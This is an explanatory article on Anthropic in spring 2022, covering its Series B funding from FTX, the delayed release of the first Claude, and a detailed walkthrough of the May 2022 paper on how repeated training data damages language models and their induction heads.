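# Anthropic in May 2022: the repeated-data paper and a research lab without a product

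## Anthropic in spring 2022: its money, its papers and the model it did not release

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the language model Claude. In spring 2022 it published research papers but had not yet released Claude or any other product. In one of these papers, "Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data", published on 21 May 2022, Danny Hernandez and colleagues reported that a language model can get markedly worse when a small part of its training text is repeated many times. Three weeks earlier Anthropic had announced $580 million in new funding, most of it from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. At about the same time it was training the first version of Claude, which it then held back for most of a year.

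The founders came from OpenAI, the lab that built GPT-3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, had both been vice presidents there. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021, and its registration that January supports this. SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) gives the year as 2020, while the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives May 2021. In May 2021 the company raised its first large sum, a Series A round of $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long worried about the dangers of AI. James McClave, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and a foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, also invested. A year later about 40 people worked at Anthropic.

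### Loss, scale and the founders' earlier work

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. In training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

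The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats, and these values are averaged over the text. A loss of 3 nats per token means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 13.5%. Researchers care most about test loss, the loss on text the model never trained on, because a model can score well on its training text just by memorizing it.

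An epoch is one full pass over a set of training data. Labs in this period mostly aimed for one epoch or less, but they repeated some sources. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about three passes over Wikipedia and less than one pass over the scraped web pages. Labs repeated the text they thought was good without knowing much about what the repetition did.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models". Four of its ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) went on to co-found Anthropic. They trained a large number of models, the biggest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that test loss fell along a power law as the models grew. With enough data, the loss L of a model with N parameters was roughly

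L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Because the exponent is so small, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes a model some 9,000 times bigger. Loss also falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, so doubling the number of tokens cuts it by about 6% if the model is large enough to benefit. A joint formula covers cases where model size and data are both limited, and the scarcer of the two then holds the model back. Researchers call fits like these scaling laws. They were useful because a lab could train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before paying to train it.

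Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to be trained on less text. Kaplan's team concluded that labs should use extra computation mostly to make models larger. With ten times the computation, a lab should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that the same group led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter.

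That advice turned out to be wrong, or at least badly lopsided. On 29 March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's AI lab DeepMind published "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model in it. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so ten times the computation calls for roughly three times the parameters and three times the text. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments to the parameters and is supposed to shrink toward the end of training. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. This made short runs look worse than they should have, and the case for training large models on modest amounts of text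 rested on comparisons among those runs.

DeepMind then tested its rule by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as its earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on nearly every task DeepMind tried.

The Chinchilla result implied that a lab with a given computing budget should train a smaller model on more text. It also meant that labs would run short of good text much sooner, since a hundredfold increase in computation now required ten times as many tokens, rather than about three times as many under Kaplan's formula. A lab without enough fresh text would have to repeat some of what it had. Hernandez and colleagues had been studying this problem, but they noted that they had trained their models before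 Chinchilla appeared.

### The papers before May 2022

Anthropic's first papers came out from December 2021 on, and they fall into two lines of work, with one paper standing a little apart.

One line of research aimed to make a model behave like a useful assistant. In "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" (December 2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues first tried simple methods, such as putting a long set of example conversations before the user's question. They found that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless somewhat reduced the abilities of small models but had very little effect on those of large ones. In April 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues published "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". Paid workers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies. The researchers trained a second model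 to predict these choices, then used its predictions to train the assistant. Anthropic released the workers' choices as a dataset for other labs.

The other line of research studied what happens inside a model. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (December 2021), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, examined toy models of at most two layers and showed how to read some of their behavior directly from the parameters. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (March 2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, extended the study of one mechanism, induction heads, from toy models to larger ones. Induction heads are attention heads, small components of the network, that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. They appear during a short stretch of training in which the model also abruptly gets better at using its context. The evidence was causal for small models but, as the team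 said, mostly correlational for large ones. The May paper used these heads to gauge the damage that repeated data did to a model.

Deep Ganguli and colleagues wrote the paper in between, "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (February 2022). It starts from the Kaplan curves, which show average loss falling smoothly and predictably with scale. Yet a particular skill, such as adding three-digit numbers, can be absent in one model and present in the next size up. A developer can therefore predict quite precisely how well a model will score overall but have little idea what it will be able to do. The paper also discusses what this means for policy, since companies have good reason to build such systems even though they can't list the harms in advance.

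### The Series B and the FTX money

In Anthropic's funding announcement on 29 April 2022, Dario Amodei likewise said the company would explore "the predictable scaling properties of machine learning systems" while looking closely at the unpredictable ways in which abilities and safety problems emerge. Anthropic said the $580 million was for "large-scale experimental infrastructure" to study and improve the safety of models that take a great deal of computation. SiliconANGLE, reporting the round that day, listed scaling laws among the company's research priorities, as a route to more efficient training. Amodei also spoke of assembling the pieces for "usable, integrated AI systems", so a product was at least a future possibility.

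Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Caroline Ellison, who worked at his trading firm Alameda Research, and Nishad Singh, who worked at FTX, also invested. McClave, Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research had invested in the first round and did so again. Bankman-Fried put in about $500 million of the $580 million for a stake of about 13.5%, which implies a value of about $3.7 billion for a company of 40 people. Tallinn has since written that FTX bought non-voting shares when the company was already well under way.

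Sources disagree about when the money arrived. The U.S. government's *United States v. Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023), a letter from federal prosecutors to the judge at his fraud trial, dates the investment to April 2022. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024), a data vendor's summary, gives a closing date of 28 April 2022, though the vendor works out such dates by its own method. Journalists tend to give earlier dates. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), a Chinese business article whose title means roughly "the most regrettable investment ever", dates the transfer through Alameda to October 2021 but cites no document for this. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, follows the *New York Times* in giving late 2021, and Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* also gives 2021.

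FTX held 44,539,240 Series B shares, according to the bankruptcy papers that Huxiu cites, and Notice.co lists the Series B price as $11.2261 a share. At that price, the shares come to within about $2,000 of $500 million. So FTX paid the ordinary price of the round, which fits the prosecutors' date for the shares but doesn't show when FTX paid. Investors sometimes pay months before a round formally closes, and if that happened here, both dates could be right.

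Hernandez and colleagues trained their models before the Chinchilla paper appeared on 29 March 2022, so the FTX money could have paid for them only if it came in October 2021 rather than late April 2022. But they hardly needed it. Their models had up to 800 million parameters and were each trained on 100 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the largest run took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/650 of what GPT-3 took. The $124 million from 2021 could cover even a good number of such runs.

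FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $8 billion short of what it owed its customers, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Prosecutors said the money for the Anthropic investment had come from customer deposits. The bankruptcy estate sold the shares in two batches in 2024 for a total of about $1.34 billion. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, the same holding would have been worth $43.3 billion at the first day's closing price, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). That figure is correct only if each old share had become ten.

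### The first Claude

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Time* magazine reported that the company finished training it that summer. The two accounts may refer to different stages, since a lab first trains a model on raw text and then spends weeks or months turning it into an assistant. Either way, the training took place within a few months of the Series B and the repeated-data paper.

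Anthropic did not release the model, Claude, until March 2023. It said then that it had decided to put safety research ahead of public deployment, and that it was releasing Claude because the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. This implies that in 2022 Claude was ahead of anything the public could use, though nobody outside the company could check that at the time.

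Amodei gave a fuller account in February 2026, on a podcast with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said the company had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic then felt free to follow. He estimated that the world "probably gained a few months". He thought Anthropic had given up a lot in return, probably including the lead in consumer AI.

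These two accounts are compatible, but the emphasis has shifted. In the 2023 account, Anthropic kept the model internal mainly because it was useful for research, and the worry about showing off new capabilities was secondary. By 2026 that worry was the only reason given, and the decision was presented as a sacrifice. Amodei has an obvious interest in the second version, but its core was on record by March 2023, well before anyone could estimate what the delay had cost. "A few months" also seems about right as an upper limit, given that ChatGPT appeared only about half a year after Claude's training.

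### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

In the 2023 essay, Anthropic also divided its research into three categories. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at tasks in general, and it includes anything that makes language models more efficient. Alignment capabilities research develops new methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, such as the human-feedback training of April 2022. Alignment science tests whether those methods work and studies what happens inside models, and it includes the circuits and induction-head papers. The company said it generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI.

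Some people in AI safety think this restraint came too late. They argue that before 2020, spending tens of millions of dollars on one training run was a gamble. In their account, the Kaplan paper made it closer to an investment with a predictable return, GPT-3 confirmed the prediction, and other labs followed. The researchers responsible were among those most worried about AI moving too fast, and they went on to start another company that needed ever larger models. These critics think the researchers' careful publishing after 2021 does little to make up for what they had already revealed.

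Anthropic has not disputed the premise. In its essay, it presents scaling laws as a reason to expect rapid progress and takes some pride in its founders' part in discovering them. Its defense of working with large models is general, not aimed at any one critic. Anthropic argues that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a lab that stays far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong thing. It called this a "difficult trade-off" and said it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from hastening dangerous deployments.

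That is a reasonable argument for having big models, but a weaker one for telling everybody how to plan them. Under the company's own later rule, the Kaplan paper looks like work it would have kept back. A better defense is that someone else would have made the discovery anyway. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar power laws in 2017, and any well-funded lab could have found the trend. Tallinn defends his own investment in much the same way. He grants that the criticism is fair, but thinks the founders would have had no trouble raising the money elsewhere. Nobody can test either claim. The paper seems likely to have brought the rush forward, but it is quite unclear whether it did so by months or years.

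The repeated-data paper falls into two categories of this scheme. One half examines how much repeated data a model can be trained on before its performance suffers. This helps anyone training a model save computation, so it is capabilities research by the company's definition. The other half studies the internal workings of the damaged models, which makes it alignment science. Anthropic published both halves ten months before it set out the policy in its essay.

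## The May 2022 experiment: how a little repeated data weakened language models

For the May 2022 paper, Danny Hernandez and colleagues trained language models on mostly new text, with a small part repeated many times. Labs were already training models on such mixtures, sometimes on purpose, as when OpenAI made extra passes over Wikipedia to train GPT-3, and sometimes by accident.

The accidental repetition came from the web, where the same text turns up in many places. By 2022 most developers of large models tried to remove the copies, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which describes an openly released model with 20 billion parameters. These efforts miss many copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched four widely used datasets for runs of 50 tokens that occurred word for word in more than one document. They also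 searched for documents that were almost the same, such as travel advertisements that differ only in city names. The makers of two of the datasets, C4 and RealNews, had already tried to remove duplicates, but Lee's team found that 3% of the documents in C4 and nearly 14% of those in RealNews were still near copies of others. One 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4.

Better deduplication tools help, but *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will probably miss some copies. People can also reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

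Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without the duplicates. Removing the duplicates never made the models meaningfully worse at predicting new text, and in some cases it cut their perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by up to 10%. Models trained without the duplicates also copied about a tenth as much of their training text word for word. These results are a good reason to remove duplicates, but they don't show which ones do the harm, because the team removed the extra copies from every group of near copies together. Most of those groups were pairs, while one had 250,933 members. To measure how much harm a given amount of repetition does, researchers had to repeat data deliberately.

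### How the team controlled the repetition

Hernandez and colleagues trained every language model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, each model saw 90 billion of these only once. The other 10 billion came from repeating a small random sample of text as many times as needed.

The team kept repeated data at 10% of the training tokens, or 10 billion tokens, and varied the size of the sample being repeated. A sample of 1 billion tokens was repeated 10 times, and a sample of 10 million was repeated 1,000 times. A sample repeated 100 times had 100 million distinct tokens, equal to 0.1% of the length of the whole run, but took up 10% of the training. The paper's abstract gives the 0.1% but not the 10%, which readers have to work out from the statement that the other 90% of the training tokens were unique.

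The researchers also varied model size, over a roughly thousandfold range up to 800 million parameters, and the share of repeated data, from 1% to 90%. They had 400 billion tokens available, mostly from filtered web pages and books, so they never ran short of new text for the unrepeated part.

For comparison, the researchers trained models of various sizes on new text only and fitted a power law to the losses. This let them convert any damaged model's test loss into an effective model size, meaning the size of an undamaged model with the same loss. The conversion is useful because a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. By the Kaplan formula, halving a model's size raises its loss by only about 5%.

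### What happened to the 800-million-parameter model

The damage depended heavily on how often the sample was repeated. Repeating a large sample a few times left the model performing almost as well as it would have without repetition, and repeating a tiny sample many thousands of times also did little harm. Performance dropped sharply between these extremes.

The 800-million-parameter model performed worst at roughly 100 repeats. Hernandez and colleagues put its effective size there at 400 million parameters in their abstract and about 340 million in their results. Training an 800-million-parameter model takes twice as much computation as training a 400-million-parameter model on the same amount of text, so by that measure at least half of the computation was wasted.

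Having less new text can't explain this. The Kaplan formula suggests that leaving out the 10 billion repeated tokens would have raised the loss by at most about 1%, so the model would have been better off without them.

Smaller models were hurt most at higher numbers of repeats. At 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters performed like models 0.55 times their size, while a model with about a billion parameters still performed like one 0.8 times its size. At 122 repeats, performance suffered most in models with about a billion parameters. This is a problem for a lab that relies on scaling laws, because it could test a mixture of data on small models, see losses fall along a neat line, and then find that a larger model trained on the same mixture does much worse than the line predicts.

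The damage also depended on the fraction of tokens that were repeated. With 3% repeated, the worst choice of repeats reduced effective size by a factor of 1.15 at most. With 50%, it reduced the 800-million-parameter model's effective size to about a tenth, and with 90% the paper reports a 73-fold reduction. These larger reductions are less surprising than the main result, since a model that spends 90% of its training on repeats sees only 10 billion new tokens.

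### Double descent

Hernandez and colleagues recognized this pattern as a form of double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that this often happens as a model grows, with the peak around the point where the model can barely fit every training example. Statisticians had traditionally expected only the first fall and the rise, because a model with too many parameters starts to fit the accidents of its training data. Later work found similar curves when researchers varied the length of training or the amount of data instead of the model's size.

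The paper's new result was that a language model can go through double descent on a small part of its data and get worse at predicting text in general. Large models had seemed safe from this because a model with 800 million parameters can't come close to memorizing 100 billion tokens that it sees once each, but it may well be able to memorize 100 million tokens that it sees 100 times. The damage appeared at about the point where models began to overfit the repeated sample, meaning they predicted it far better than they predicted new text.

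The effect is easiest to see in the learning curves, which track test loss during a single training run. With 90% of the tokens repeated, the test loss of some 800-million-parameter models fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again. With 50% repeated, there was a long plateau instead of a rise. A plateau is harder to notice, because loss curves also flatten in healthy runs. A lab would need a comparison run, or a separate measurement of the loss on the repeated text, to be sure something was wrong.

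### Why memorizing can pay

It is still odd that repeated text making up 10% of the training tokens could do so much damage when the other 90% was new. The paper explains this with a short calculation. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a 400-million-parameter model about 2.2. A model's loss on text it has memorized completely is 0, because it gives every correct token a probability of 100%.

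Training pushes down the average loss over all the training tokens, whether they are repeated or not. Without any memorizing, the average for the larger model is 2.0. Now suppose that the model memorizes the repeated 10%, and that this uses up so much of its capacity that it predicts all other text only as well as a model half its size. The average becomes

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly less than 2.0, so training favors memorizing. Test loss covers only new text, and it has risen from 2.0 to 2.2.

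The margin looks thin partly because the numbers are rough. If halving the model raises its loss by only 5%, as the Kaplan formula suggests, the average loss is about 1.90 and memorizing is clearly worthwhile. If L is the loss without memorizing and f is the repeated fraction, memorizing lowers the average loss as long as the loss on new text stays below L / (1 − f). That limit is 2.22 nats for a repeated fraction of 10% and 4.0 nats for 50%. Even a model cut to a tenth of its effective size would be well below the 4.0 limit. This calculation explains why training would favor memorizing despite the damage, but it can't be used to predict how large the damage will be.

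The harm depends on how much of the model's capacity the memorizing takes up, so it is confined to a middle range of repetition. If 5% of the data appears twice, the model can't memorize it because there is too much text and each piece appears too rarely. If 0.01% of the data appears 1,000 times, the model memorizes it easily, but those 10 million tokens take up little capacity. The harm occurs in between, where the repeated sample is small enough to memorize and large enough to crowd out other things.

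This account is plausible, but the paper offered it as a hypothesis and did not measure how many parameters the memorized text occupied. The calculation also does not explain the second descent, when test loss falls again late in training.

### The harmful range and the warning for large models

To predict which combinations of model size and repetition are dangerous, the team marked the points on either side of each peak where the damage was half its maximum on a logarithmic scale. Both edges of the harmful range followed a power law,

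E = k × N^α

where E is the number of epochs on the repeated text and N is the number of parameters. The exponents are negative because larger models suffer at fewer repeats. Putting in 800 million parameters, the size of the model in the main result, and 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, gives these ranges:

| Edge of the range | k | α | Epochs at 800 million parameters | Epochs at 175 billion parameters |
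|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4.2 × 10^6 | −0.56 | about 43 | about 2 |
| Upper | 5.1 × 10^7 | −0.50 | about 1,800 | about 122 |

The last column is the source of the paper's warning that repeating data as little as twice could significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Hernandez and colleagues cautioned developers of models like GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher about overfitting good sources such as Wikipedia and books. GPT-3 made about three passes over Wikipedia, which would put it just inside the range.

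The figure of two epochs is uncertain because GPT-3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, so a small error in the exponent can change the estimate considerably. At 100 million parameters, the formula gives a lower edge of about 140 epochs. If the edge fell from there with an exponent of −0.45 instead of −0.56, it would reach about 5 epochs at 175 billion parameters, and three passes over Wikipedia would be outside the range.

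The exponents were only approximate. Each curve had only six points, and the team drew straight lines between them to find the boundaries. The runs with 1% repeated data were too noisy to use. A clean trend appeared only when the researchers averaged the results for the five larger fractions, and they said they were not claiming very accurate boundaries. A related extrapolation has since failed over a much shorter range. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), power laws fitted to small models overestimated how much the best number of repeats would fall as models grew to 520 million parameters.

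The fixed number of training tokens is a bigger problem, and the paper lists it first among its limitations. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens. That is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter models, about six times the Chinchilla rule of thumb, and tens of thousands per parameter for the smallest models. A model the size of GPT-3 would get less than one. The prediction of harm at two epochs therefore applies to a 175-billion-parameter model trained on a third of the text that GPT-3 had. The researchers expected somewhat less harm in real models, since longer training can carry a model past the peak. But the peak does not depend on the fixed budget. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, found one at an intermediate number of repeats when they matched the amount of text to the size of the model.

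The peak also appeared in computer code. When the team trained models on Python with half of the tokens repeated, the harmful range of repetition was broadly similar, and a second epoch still fell inside it for models with about 200 billion parameters. These fits were noisier than the ones for ordinary text. The team had less than half as many sets of runs to average, and only 45 billion tokens of Python, so the models trained on even the supposedly unrepeated part about twice. Programmers also often copy each other's code, which adds uncontrolled repetition.

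For a lab deciding whether to repeat Wikipedia, the choice of repeated text may matter more than any of this. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a random sample, no better than the rest of the data. A lab repeats Wikipedia because it expects a second pass over a good source to teach the model more than a first pass over a mediocre web page. That benefit could offset some of the harm, but the experiment could not measure it. The authors thought it plausible that their results would carry over to better text but didn't test this.

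The authors also did not test the usual defenses against overfitting, such as stopping training early, switching off random parts of the network at each step (dropout) or continually pulling the parameters toward zero (weight decay). They thought differences in such settings could move the edges of the harmful range considerably.

Finally, the researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on standard language tasks. A model can overfit as measured by loss and still do well on tasks, as OpenAI had found when training models to follow instructions. So the damaged model, with an effective size of 400 million parameters, might not have answered questions or written summaries as badly as a model of that size.

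## What repetition damaged inside the models

Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition hurt some abilities more than others. Effective model size therefore does not fully describe the damage, because a damaged 800-million-parameter model does not behave just like a healthy one half its size. Repetition especially hurt copying, the ability to reuse text from earlier in the same passage. The team then looked for the damage in induction heads, the part of the network that Anthropic's interpretability researchers thought was responsible for copying.

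### How a model copies a name

A language model processes text in layers, and attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head assigns a weight to each token so far and brings in information mainly from those with the most weight. Heads in later layers can use the information that heads in earlier layers added.

The models in the experiment processed the name Dursley as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name first appears, a head in an early layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so "ley" now carries the information that "urs" came before it. When the name appears again and the model reaches "urs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, uses that information to find the earlier "ley". It then copies "ley", which raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

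The procedure the two heads carry out doesn't depend on any facts about the Dursleys, and it works just as well on a string of random tokens. Hernandez and colleagues therefore treated copying as a form of generalization, the opposite of memorizing. This simple account comes from two-layer, attention-only models. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complicated in larger models but still works by matching and retrieving.

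A one-layer model can't do this, because it has no earlier layer to leave the marks. It can still copy more crudely with skip-trigrams, which are patterns of three tokens with a gap after the first. If "ters" has occurred earlier and the current token is "Pot", a head can raise the probability of "ters", whether or not "ters" followed "Pot" the last time. The model's parameters must already associate the two tokens, so skip-trigrams are closer to a stored list than to a general rule.

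### The copying and prefix matching tests

Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by joining 11 copies of the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book and computing each model's loss on the result. A model that copies well should have high loss only on the first copy, because it can use that copy to predict the rest.

When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens, at the most damaging number of repeats, the models' effective size fell by up to a factor of three on the copying test, compared with at most 1.15 on ordinary test loss. If memorizing had just made the models smaller, the two factors would have matched. The factor of three should be read with some caution, because small differences in score convert to large differences in model size where the score improves slowly with size. The team also converted the two scores differently, using a power law for test loss and interpolation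 between undamaged models for copying.

Another version of the test avoids this problem by measuring the loss on each successive copy of the paragraph. For most models the loss fell as the copies accumulated. For two-layer models trained with half their tokens repeated, at the peak of the damage, it did not fall at all, even after ten copies. The team repeated the test with only the first 125 of the paragraph's 1,463 characters and again saw almost no improvement, so the length of the passage was not the problem.

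The researchers then measured the induction heads themselves with a prefix matching score. They gave each model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again, and measured how much attention each head paid to the right place in the first copy. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, define such a score for a string of s tokens as

P = (1 / (s − 1)) × Σ A(s + i, i + 1), summed over i from 1 to s − 1

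where A(s + i, i + 1) is the attention that the head pays, from the i-th token of the second copy, to the token that followed it in the first. A perfect induction head scores 1. In the eight small open models examined in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best heads scored between 0.87 and 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

With 3% repeated data, the prefix matching score fell as if the models had shrunk by a factor of 1.47 on average. That number comes from the figure and agrees with the 32% reduction in the paper's summary of results, but the main text gives a factor of two for the same condition without explaining the difference. By either number, repetition damaged prefix matching more than test loss, but less than it damaged copying in the worst cases. The damage to prefix matching was disproportionate only when the repeated fraction was between 3% and 20%, while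 the damage to copying was disproportionate at every fraction the team tried.

In an extreme case, a model with 1.5 million parameters was trained on data in which half of the tokens were repeats. Its test loss matched that of a 30,000-parameter model, but its prefix matching score matched that of a 2,000-parameter model, and it could no longer copy paragraphs at all. Both of those smaller sizes are extrapolations well below anything the team trained, so only the gap between them means much.

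### Potters and Dursleys

The team also compared damaged and healthy models token by token on the Harry Potter paragraph, using attention-only models with one or two layers. The clearest example comes from a one-layer model trained with 10% repeated data. At the last three appearances of "Potters", the healthy model gave "ters" a probability of more than 97% after "Pot", while the damaged model gave it less than 4%. The loss on that token rose from about 0.03 nats to more than 3.2 nats.

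Two-layer models gave a more mixed picture. The damaged one was sometimes slightly better at repeated names, but its failures were dramatic:

| Text to complete | Healthy model | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|
| "ley" in the second "Dursley" | 92% | 10% |
| "leys" in the second "Dursleys" | 44% | 4.9% |
| "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

The last row is the most informative because "unDursleyish" appears nowhere else in the paragraph. To predict it correctly, a model has to recognize part of a familiar name inside an invented word, which a broken induction head would make harder.

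Hernandez and colleagues tried to find out how the induction head had broken. In an attention-only model, each head adds directly to the scores from which the model calculates its next-token probabilities, so researchers can measure each head's contribution to a prediction. The induction head might have been adding too little to the right token's score, or other heads might have been outweighing it. The team found no clear evidence for either explanation. They report in the appendix that both effects seemed to be weakly present, and that the token-by-token comparison was easier to understand.

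The paper's discussion section suggests that in one two-layer model, the pressure to memorize caused a skip-trigram head to replace the induction head entirely. But the appendix identifies an apparent induction head in a damaged two-layer model. These may be different models, but the attribution analysis doesn't establish that the replacement happened.

### The damage after fine-tuning

Labs often train a model on general text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower kind of data. Hernandez and colleagues fine-tuned damaged models on Python code to see whether the harm would wear off, and much of it did. The models soon forgot the repeated text, and in one comparison a damaged model caught up with an undamaged one after several billion tokens. But in the worst case, it would have been better to skip the first stage, because the fine-tuned model's effective size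 was still 1.6 times smaller than that of a model trained on Python from scratch.

The paper is inconsistent about how much repeated data the model behind this 1.6-fold loss was pre-trained on. The results section gives 50%, while the discussion and the figure's caption give 90%, so 90% is probably correct. The higher figure makes the finding less alarming, since few labs would fill nine-tenths of a training run with repeats.

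If memorized text only took up capacity, forgetting it should have freed that capacity quickly. The slow recovery suggests that repetition also left the rest of the network in a worse state, though the team didn't check this by examining the induction heads of the fine-tuned models.

### Did the loss of copying cause the rise in test loss?

The researchers found that damage to copying and damage to induction heads occurred together, and suggested this as a possible mechanism for the wider harm, but they didn't show that one caused the other. Memorizing could have used up capacity and weakened both, along with much else. The researchers could have tested the causal claim by repairing the induction heads in a damaged model, or breaking them in a healthy one, and measuring the test loss, but they did neither.

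Some of the paper's results suggest that damage to induction heads can't fully explain the effects of repetition. One-layer models also went through double descent, though they have no induction heads. The "Potters" example comes from a one-layer model, so it shows damage to skip-trigrams. Text-trained models also did disproportionately badly on Python code, but mostly when 50% or 90% of their training tokens were repeats. At those fractions, prefix matching no longer degraded more than test loss did.

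An experiment by Şahin and colleagues suggests that the loss of copying could be large enough to explain the rise in test loss. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total, so training did little to reward copying. Only one of the model's 128 attention heads ever reached a prefix matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Early in training, its loss on ordinary text was 3.76 nats, against 2.67 for the ordinary model. When the team left out the same number of tokens at random, the loss was 2.70, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the gap.

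The gap of 1.09 nats is about five times the roughly 0.2 nats between an 800-million-parameter model and a model half its size. The gap probably overstates the value of copying, because the altered model seems to have learned to avoid repetition. A partial loss of copying could still plausibly account for much of the damage in larger models, though nobody has shown that it does.

Hernandez and colleagues' second conclusion has held up less well. They thought the joint damage strengthened the case for induction heads as the source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use what it has read in the current passage. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, well beyond literal copying.

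Researchers have used the term "in-context learning" for two things. Olsson's team measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Most people now mean the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing". In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Eric Todd and colleagues identified attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task. Only some of these were induction heads.

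*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with task-coding heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The study disabled heads of one kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads hurt learning from examples about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling task-coding heads hurt it badly. On the older measure, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Earlier studies had also credited induction heads with the effects of heads that belonged to both groups.

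Many task-coding heads started out as induction heads, so damage to induction heads early in training might still have mattered later. Yin and Steinhardt thought the simpler induction heads might help models develop task-coding heads. The model that Şahin's team discouraged from copying is evidence against this. It averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks whose answers can't be found by copying, nearly the same as the ordinary model's 20.6%, and it learned them at about the same point in training.

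So the 2022 tests show that repetition damages copying, but they provide much less evidence about learning from examples. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that repetition can also make induction heads form sooner in small models. In their simplest model, doubling the number of times the relevant token appears within a passage roughly halves the wait. Repeating an item across many training examples also helps, but the advantage is temporary, and more realistic models begin to overfit.

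### Memorized examples in a toy model

Four of the paper's authors returned to memorization in January 2023 with *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter et al., 2023), which used a model small enough to draw. Each input had 10,000 possible features, nearly all of them zero, and the model had to compress it to two numbers and then reconstruct it. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting them share neurons, which causes some interference.

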